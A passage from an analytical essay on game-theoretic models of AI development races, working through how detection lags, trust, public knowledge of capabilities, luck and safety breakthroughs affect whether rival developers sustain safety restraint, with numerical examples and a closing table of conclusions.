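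But a rival that knows about this tolerance can go fast every second round without ever facing retaliation. It averages 5.5 in the safety game, more than it would get by cooperating. More forgiving strategies can also lose badly to a player who never cooperates. In the turn-taking game, the Forgiver strategy earned 174.8 against itself but lost 36.1 against a constant defector, while the copier gained 5.1.

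Forgiveness is even harder when one fast round decides the race, because a developer that overlooks the first violation has already lost. An honest misreading is also harder to repair than an accidental violation. A developer that breaks the rules by accident knows it was at fault and can accept the retaliation, whereas two developers with different reports may each believe the other cheated first.

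### How much delay restraint can survive

Late news causes a different problem by letting a cheater profit before anyone responds. Suppose two developers with the payoffs above agree to stay safe, and each will go fast forever once it learns the other has cheated. The news takes k rounds to arrive. Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the current one. δ is below 1 if the developer is impatient or the race may end.

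1. A developer that never cheats gets 5 every round. In total this is worth 5/(1 − δ).
2. A cheater gets 6 for k rounds and 3 in every round after that. This is worth (6 − 3δᵏ)/(1 − δ).
3. Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, so 5 ≥ 6 − 3δᵏ.
4. This means that δᵏ must be at least 1/3.

| Weight on the next round, δ | Longest delay that restraint survives |
|---|---|
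| 0.5 | 1 round |
| 0.8 | 4 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds |
| 0.95 | 21 rounds |

If a round is a month and the only reason to discount the future is that the race may end, a weight of 0.8 means a 20% chance each month that it does. Restraint could then survive even if rivals took up to four months to discover cheating. Rivals learned of the missing biological filters at Anthropic about 15 months after the failure began. That was an admitted lapse, not a broken agreement, but for restraint to survive a delay that long, the chance of the race ending could be no more than about 7% a month. Restraint can survive the least delay near the end of the race, when each developer thinks the next few months may settle the outcome.

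Detection at random times deters cheating better than detection after a fixed delay of the same average length. At δ = 0.8, a one-in-eight chance each round that the rival discovers the cheating is enough to deter it. Discovery then takes eight rounds on average, twice the longest fixed delay that would deter it. Random timing works better because the cheater cares less about distant rounds, so early discoveries hurt it more than late ones help. Unannounced inspections can therefore be less frequent than scheduled reports and still deter as much.

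Threatening to go fast forever strongly deters cheating, but it also means that a single false alarm permanently ends the agreement. With a 5% error rate and a 20% chance of the race ending each round, the chance of this happening before the race is over is about 35%. It falls to about 2% if each developer waits one more round for an independent check that is just as accurate. However, the extra round adds to the delay in responding to cheating. At δ = 0.8, the agreement can still hold with this added delay if reports take three rounds, but not if they already take four.

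More general theory suggests that mutual restraint can survive delays if the players are patient. The folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends this result to signals that arrive after random lags. Players in its model wait before responding so that late signals have time to arrive. The patience condition is hard to meet in an AI race, because waiting makes sense only if the race is likely to continue.

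### Learning whether a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a race between two firms that advance at the same speed and can restrain themselves only by stopping permanently. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible while either is still advancing, but not once both have stopped. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

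If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium both stop racing by the point where a firm would not advance further even if its rival's technology stayed the same. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then let the news arrive after a random detection lag. We treat the unit of time in their worked example as a year. A racing firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 25%. Disaster arrives after one year of racing on average, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. For a firm now earning 1 a year, stopping together is worth 10, and racing forever is worth about 1.2.

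If the average lag is longer than 15 years, endless racing is self-enforcing. A firm that stopped alone would probably suffer the disaster before its rival noticed, so each firm does better to keep racing as long as the other does. Both firms stopping is still an equilibrium, but they may not reach it.

Fifteen years is far longer than any delay rivals are likely to face in practice. The threshold is this high because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, so even a 6% chance that the rival hears in time is worth taking. If firms discount the future at 50% a year instead, the threshold falls to three years. In this model, then, noticing cheating late is mainly a danger when firms care little about the future, or when progress is very profitable compared with the risk.

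Below the threshold, every equilibrium of the example ends with both firms stopping, but each firm would prefer the other to stop first. The firm that stops second gains a small lead before it learns that the other has stopped. This lead is roughly proportional to the delay, so firms have little reason to hold out when the delay is short.

### When faster news makes things worse

Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop, whatever it learns. The race can then end with both firms stopping at an agreed moment, or with one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. Faster news has opposite effects on these two outcomes.

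Fast news helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival learns about it sooner and follows. But it weakens an agreement to stop together, because each firm is tempted to continue until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting when confirmation arrives sooner. The table gives the value of both choices when the rival is rational, and the outcome when each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational.

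| Average lag | Stopping first | Waiting for confirmation | Outcome at 8% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.2 | 4.1 | Rational firms stop at once, or both race forever |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 | Both race forever |
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 | Two rational firms race forever at most 38% of the time |

Cutting the average lag from four years to one removes the good outcome. An agreement to stop together no longer holds because developers now lose too little by checking before they stop, and news is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile. At this level of trust, the harmful range is from about seven months to about 2.3 years. Below seven months, faster news helps again.

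More trust closes the gap. If each firm thinks there is a 17% chance that its rival is rational, then as news gets faster, it rewards being the first to stop before it undermines an agreement to stop together. With very little trust (below about 5% in the example), the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium, even when news is instant. These percentages are low only because racing is so deadly in the example, but in general a firm won't stop if it believes its rival will carry on regardless.

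News in this model may arrive late but is always accurate, so a firm that hears its rival has stopped can be certain of it. The rival also can't resume. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their limit on the race no longer applies if stopping is reversible. Firms could then keep racing past it under the threat that rivals would resume, although the same threats might support an earlier stop.

### Learning how far a rival has advanced

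Slowing down is often more realistic than stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. A shared safety threshold rises at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed, and there is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below it. Pacing means that the firms keep exactly to this threshold.

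Suppose the risk above the threshold is a constant λ per year. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, where α is larger than β.

1. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the risk λ. If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β) without risk. Pacing is better for them if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).
2. Suppose the rival races whatever happens. A leading firm gains α − gα in profit growth by racing instead of pacing, and takes on the risk λ. It prefers to pace for a while if λ is above (1 − g)α.

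The equilibria depend on two thresholds of annual risk, which are 5% and 10% when α is 20% a year, β is 10% and g is one half. Below the first threshold, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium, since either firm can secure the payoff from joint racing by racing alone. Between the two thresholds, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above the second, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would rather slow down even if its rival is reckless.

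Companies can also use models internally that rivals have not yet seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before a new capability becomes public, begins to earn money and adds to the risk. A firm that secretly speeds up extends its lead throughout the lag, and keeps that lead even if its rival then races too. The next table gives the longest lag at which firms in the same example can sustain pacing, if they discount the future at 30% a year.

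| Risk per year above the threshold | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7.5% | About 2.7 years |
| 9% | About 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Hidden progress matters most when the danger is just large enough to make cooperation worthwhile. When the danger is greater, a firm has less to gain from a secret lead, because using it exposes the firm to the same disaster. In this version of the model, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so revealing internal progress makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag.

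Neither model requires a firm to observe its rival's safety level. *Racing to Ruin* does not include precautions, and firms in the pacing model do not control the safety threshold. A company that kept to the agreed speed would therefore count as fully cooperative even if it skipped every test of its own system.

The pacing model also assumes that firms read capabilities without error once they are public. For intermediate risks, the strategy that sustains pacing is to race forever after any observation that doesn't fit the agreed speed. In practice, even with private data, METR couldn't rule out that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. A rival that raced at the first such doubt might end the agreement over a measurement error, while one that waited for better evidence would give a firm that was cheating more time to build its lead.

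## Which conclusions of race models hold without visible safety

Doubts about whether safety is visible count against only some conclusions of race models, because the conclusions depend on different kinds of information and some require none about rivals' conduct.

### Competition lowers safety below the level developers would jointly choose

In the two-team example from the Armstrong model, neither team knows its own or the other's capability, enmity is 1 and μ is 1.5. Their combined payoff is highest if both take full precautions. Suppose both do, and then one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

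1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/1.5. Its AI is almost certain to work, so the extra chance is worth about 0.67ε.
2. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work. This costs it 0.5ε.
3. The team gains 0.17ε overall, so it makes the cut.
4. Its rival gets nothing unless it wins, so it loses 0.67ε. Together the teams lose 0.5ε.

A team that cuts safety takes part of the prize from the other team, which adds nothing to their joint payoff, and makes a disaster more likely. The rival doesn't react at any step, so the result is the same whether or not it can see the cut. The conclusion fails only when capability matters so much (μ at least en) that each team already prefers full safety.

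*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats the mechanism behind this shortfall as familiar and tries to measure it. It divides the pressure to race into impatience, the danger a laboratory imposes on others, and the contest for the prize.

Visibility doesn't remove the shortfall either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger grows as the technology advances. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and the annual hazard starts at 10% and grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year. The two firms would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 25%, after about 2.3 years. But each firm counts only its own gain from continuing, so both race until the hazard reaches 50%, after about 4.0 years. By then the chance that a disaster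 has happened is 63%, compared with 31% at the earlier date.

### When developers misjudge their own safety

Developers' uncertainty about their own safety doesn't by itself change the result, because payoffs in the Armstrong model are proportional to the safety level s. If a team takes precautions that it expects to give a safety level of 0.75, and the true level is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.85, its expected payoff is the same as with a certain 0.75. It therefore makes the same choice, and the average risk is still 0.25.

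Shared overconfidence does change the result. Suppose every team believes that it and its rivals are safer than they are by 0.1.

1. A team whose true safety is s thinks that winning is worth e(s + 0.1) more than losing. It therefore expects to gain ε × e(s + 0.1)/μ from a small cut.
2. It still expects the cut to cost ε/n.
3. The two are equal when s + 0.1 = μ/(en), which is 0.75 in the example.
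4. True safety is therefore 0.65, and the risk of disaster is 0.35 instead of 0.25.

Overconfidence lowers safety more if each team overestimates only its own safety, because a rival's win then looks less likely to be safe than the team's own. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the equilibrium safety level is 0.5 without overconfidence. It falls to 0.4 if each team overestimates both teams' safety by 0.1, and to 0.3 if each overestimates only its own by that amount.

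Errors that cancel out on average can also raise risk slightly if they affect how much safety work teams do. Suppose each team aims for a safety level of 0.75, but half overrate their precautions and stop at 0.65, while the other half underrate them and continue to 0.85. The overconfident teams are faster and win more often, so the risk rises from 0.25 to about 0.26. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* points out that a state that dislikes risk would invest less in safety if it were less sure that safety research works.

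Shared overconfidence seems the most worrying of these errors, because rivals that use similar tests may all miss the same flaw. Seeing each other's safety estimates wouldn't help them find it, since the estimates would agree.

### More rivals and more enmity raise risk

The conclusion that greater enmity never raises safety is very robust. It holds in all three of the Armstrong model's information cases, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach it in *Safety Not Guaranteed* with a quite different model. In their model, two states gradually learn more about a risky technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. Greater enmity either raises risk or has no effect, while most other factors can raise or lower risk depending on the rest.

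The number of rivals matters only if developers know that the rivals exist. In the Armstrong model with enmity 1 and μ = 1.5, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.3 if they know that there are five of them, but 0.75 if each believes that it has only one rival.

Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than recklessness, extra teams make the race safer. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The table shows the risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 and μ = 5.

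| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every capability | 9.7% | 21.9% |

At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already low. The exception therefore gives little reason to welcome more competitors in a dangerous race. It also disappears if capabilities become public, because with more teams the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

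### Knowledge of rivals' capability raises risk

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager think this is unrealistic because luck affects research on a new technology. They note that Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite in a nuclear reactor, but Soviet scientists, who were behind in the race, had already made the underlying discovery and failed to apply it.

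Their model gives two states the same choices and payoffs as teams in the Armstrong model. It adds a contest function, which turns each state's performance k (its capability minus its safety level) into a chance of winning:

probability that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. A state that leads by 0.1 in performance wins 62% of races at m = 5 and 88% at m = 20. As m approaches infinity, the model becomes the Armstrong model.

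We can see what decisiveness does by looking at two states that know they are equally capable.

1. If a state cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises from one half by ε × m/4.
2. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × mes/4.
3. The state would have won half the time anyway, so the cut costs it ε/2.
4. The gain and the cost are equal at s = 2/(me), up to the maximum of 1.

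With enmity 1 and m = 5, both states choose a safety level of 0.4. Two equally matched teams in the Armstrong model take no precautions. The table gives the risk of disaster for other cases at enmity 1, including the two pairs of capabilities from the earlier example.

| Capabilities | m = 5 | m = 20 | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and public | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 and 0.9, public | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
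| 1.4 and 0.2, public | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Unknown to both (μ = 1.5) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

More luck makes close races much safer. It also makes lopsided races slightly more dangerous, because the weaker state sometimes wins after taking few precautions. For the same reason, the race between 1.2 and 0.9 is a little riskier at m = 20 than when the higher score always wins.

Luck also affects whether it is better for capabilities to be public or for each state to know only its own. When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from states that know they are nearly tied. Such a state gains the most from a small cut in safety when luck plays little part in who wins, so it quickly becomes more careful as luck increases. When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states that try to stay in contention. These states usually trail by more, and a little extra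 luck hardly changes how much they gain by cutting safety.

Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in a highly decisive race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents this as a direct limit on the result of Armstrong et al. At μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two above about m = 6, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. At that value of m, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of races and a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%, so public knowledge can be riskier even when luck still often decides between close competitors. The other part of Armstrong et al.'s result still holds, since the risk is never higher when states know no capabilities than when each knows its own.

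Decisiveness may also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was within reach. If AI follows the same path, publishing capabilities could reduce risk early in the race and increase it near the end.

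The paper's historical cases are less convincing as evidence about safety. For example, the United States overestimated the Soviet missile program in the late 1950s and built its own missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Public information might well have slowed that race, but the size of an arsenal doesn't show how carefully it was built.

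For this argument to hold, a state needs a good estimate of the gap in capability, but it doesn't need to see its rival's precautions. The model also has an implication for safety that rivals can't see. If the loser's precautions count for 20% of overall safety and the winner's for 80%, the equilibrium in our original two-team example falls from 0.75 to 0.60, because each team gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer.

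### Reciprocity sustains safety

A developer can reward a rival's caution only if it learns something about what the rival did. If it can't see the rival's safety level, it has to use a substitute such as speed, as players could in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han.

Real progress is much less regular than in that experiment. Suppose a careful developer advances 1 step a month on average and a careless one 1.5, but luck gives each month's progress a standard deviation of 0.5. A rival that judges a developer careless if it advances more than 1.25 steps in a month will misjudge either kind 31% of the time. An error rate that high was enough to destroy a commitment in the earlier safety game. Averaging over four months lowers the error rate to 16%, but gives a cheater four months before anyone responds. If developers weight each month 0.8 times as much as the month before, four months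 is the longest delay that restraint survived.

Caution can also be hard to sustain because it leaves a developer behind. Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants who trailed in the race were more inclined to choose Unsafe. A player who stays safe against an unsafe rival therefore has two reasons to switch to Unsafe, the rival's example and the growing gap between them.

In one case, developers restrain themselves without needing to observe their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is high enough, each firm can find it in its own interest to keep to the safe speed, whatever it observes its rival doing.

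In *Racing to Ruin*, news can also arrive more slowly without making endless racing self-enforcing when the danger is greater. Doubling the hazard in the earlier example raises the threshold from an average lag of 15 years to 35 years.

### A cautious first mover slows its rivals

Learning that a rival is cautious has two opposite effects on a developer. Losing is less bad, because the winner's AI is more likely to work, but the rival has also given up some speed, which makes it easier to overtake.

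In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5. In equilibrium, the leader sets its safety at 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The second team's expected payoff from staying behind is (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.3. To overtake, it would have to lower its safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.3, so it would gain nothing by overtaking.

Now the leader raises its safety to 0.8, and the second team sees this. Staying behind is worth 0.40 to the second team. Overtaking is worth 0.50 and requires a safety level of just under 0.5, so the second team overtakes. The leader loses the race because of its extra caution, and the risk of disaster rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

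Both effects weaken as the signal becomes less reliable. Suppose the second team hears that the leader has moved to 0.8 but thinks the report may be false. If it is false, the leader is still at 0.6 and an attempt to overtake fails. The failed attempt does no harm, since a loser's precautions don't matter in this model.

| Chance that the report is true | Value of staying behind | Value of trying to overtake | Gain from trying |
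|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.050 |
| 100% | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

If an attempt cost the second team 0.03, it would ignore any report that it thought less than 30% likely to be true.

The result is more encouraging when neither team knows its capability. In our original example, where losing is worth nothing, a team's visible commitment to full safety still makes its rival more careful, because the rival can win more easily and so has more to lose from a disaster. This effect also weakens as the rival becomes less confident that the commitment is real. The rival raises its safety from 0.75 to about 0.90 if it is sure of the commitment, to about 0.85 if it thinks the commitment is 50% likely to be real, and to about 0.80 at 25%.

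When winning becomes easier, a rival that thought it had an even chance can become more careful, but one that knew it was behind can be tempted to race. A laboratory that is clearly ahead should therefore be less confident that rivals will copy its caution than a laboratory in an uncertain race should be.

Whether a leader gains by slowing down also depends on what its rival does after catching up. In one example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level. If the rival would race no matter what, the leader gets a payoff of 0.340, less than the 0.345 from racing at once. Slowing down is better for the leader only if both firms pace afterward.

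The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a way to use the same mechanism without asking a company to go first. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a publicly supported project that prioritizes safety can encourage private competitors to be more careful. Competitors would still have to believe the project was cautious and a serious contender.

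### More transparency always helps

This claim fails even if developers can make everything visible, because different kinds of information have different effects. A race can become more dangerous when capabilities are public, when the leader is visibly cautious, when news about who has stopped travels faster, or when visible precautions are rewarded.

Some information is much safer to reveal. In the pacing model, pacing never becomes harder to sustain when rivals learn of internal progress sooner. Evidence that corrects shared overconfidence should also help, because it makes every team more careful without revealing who is ahead. Asking which fact a rule would disclose, and to whom, is therefore more useful than asking whether the rule increases transparency.

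### When safety work also speeds progress

All the calculations so far assume that being safer slows a developer down. That assumption could be false even if rivals could fully observe each other's safety levels.

We can test it by changing how much safety slows a team in the Armstrong model. Suppose each unit of safety reduces speed by a units instead of one. When no team knows any team's capability, cutting safety by ε then raises a team's score by aε, and the equilibrium safety level becomes s = μ/(aen). In the two-team example, safety is 0.75 when a = 1 and 0.83 when a = 0.9. Once a falls to 0.75, both teams take full precautions. If safety work makes a team faster, a is negative and no team has a reason to cut safety.

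More realistically, safety work helps up to a point, as training a model to follow instructions does. Suppose the first 0.6 of safety doesn't reduce speed, and each further unit reduces it by one unit. The teams still choose 0.75, as before, because their choice depends on how much the last precaution slows them. If the first 0.9 doesn't reduce speed, they choose 0.9. Examples of safety work that causes no net delay therefore don't show that racing is harmless, because racing puts at risk the precautions that a company would take only if it had more time.

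Stafford and colleagues build this kind of mutual support into their model. A state that knows more can build a more capable version of the technology or a safer one. Research improves both over time, but a tradeoff remains at each moment because the state can still deploy early and take the risk.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, safer technology can also lead to more risk-taking, which they call risk compensation. In GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive tool from a research organization that studies AI policy, users imagine a breakthrough that every company knows about and that makes many AI systems safer with little loss of performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that safety research alone may not be enough.

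In the Armstrong model, suppose a breakthrough adds 0.1 to every team's safety without slowing any of them down. The calculation is the same as for shared overconfidence, except that the extra 0.1 is real. Teams cut their other precautions from 0.75 to 0.65, which makes them faster but leaves total safety at 0.75.

A free breakthrough lowers the risk only if it provides more safety than the teams would have chosen anyway. With two teams and enmity 1, it would have to provide more than 0.75. With enmity 0.8, the teams would have chosen about 0.94, so even a breakthrough providing 0.9 would leave the risk unchanged. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements start to reduce risk at a lower level when enmity is high. In their model, a breakthrough can even increase the total risk.

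A breakthrough that makes further precautions easier works differently, because it reduces what a team gains from its last cut to safety. Lowering a from 1 to 0.9, for example, raises safety from 0.75 to 0.83. If this simple model is right, a tool that halves the time needed for each additional test would do more good than a fixed improvement that every company gets automatically.

Safety spending also depends on prices and budgets. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy safety and performance separately, and studies how the price of computing power affects what they spend on safety. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, argues that progress in capabilities can enlarge a reasonable developer's safety budget if each further gain in usefulness is worth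 less to the developer. It also warns that lost usefulness may explain less than half of whether a precaution is politically feasible inside a company. Race models leave out these internal political obstacles.

Outside help with safety has a clearer benefit in the pacing model, where the firms don't produce safety themselves. If the safety threshold in the earlier example rises at 80% of the firms' maximum speed instead of half, the lowest annual risk at which pacing is possible falls from 5% to 2%, and the risk above which unconditional racing stops being an equilibrium falls from 10% to 4%. Both fall because a firm gains less from racing when the safe speed is closer to the maximum. But if the risk starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, even safety progress close to the maximum speed doesn't rule out a race.

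If safety work does speed progress, rivals also can't rely on speed as a sign of carelessness, which is their best substitute for observing safety directly. A fast developer might be careless, or it might have better tools for finding faults in its own systems. A conditional strategy that punished speed would then punish some of the most careful developers.

The table lists the main conclusions and what each requires.

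| Conclusion | What developers must know about rivals | Does it hold if safety is invisible? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition lowers safety below the joint choice | That rivals exist, and roughly what they want | Yes, unless full safety is already each team's best choice |
| More enmity raises risk | The same | Yes |
| More rivals raise risk | How many there are | Usually, but not when teams know only their own capability and it matters far more than recklessness |
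| Public knowledge of capability is riskier than private knowledge | Their capability | Only in highly decisive races |
| Reciprocity sustains safety | Their past safety, or their speed as a substitute | Only if speed is a good guide to safety |
| A cautious first mover slows its rivals | The commitment | No, and a visible commitment can fail if the rival knows it is behind |
| More transparency always helps | Depends on what is disclosed | No, and it also fails if safety is visible |
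| Safety breakthroughs reduce risk | That rivals have the breakthrough too | Only if they are very large or make further precautions cheaper |
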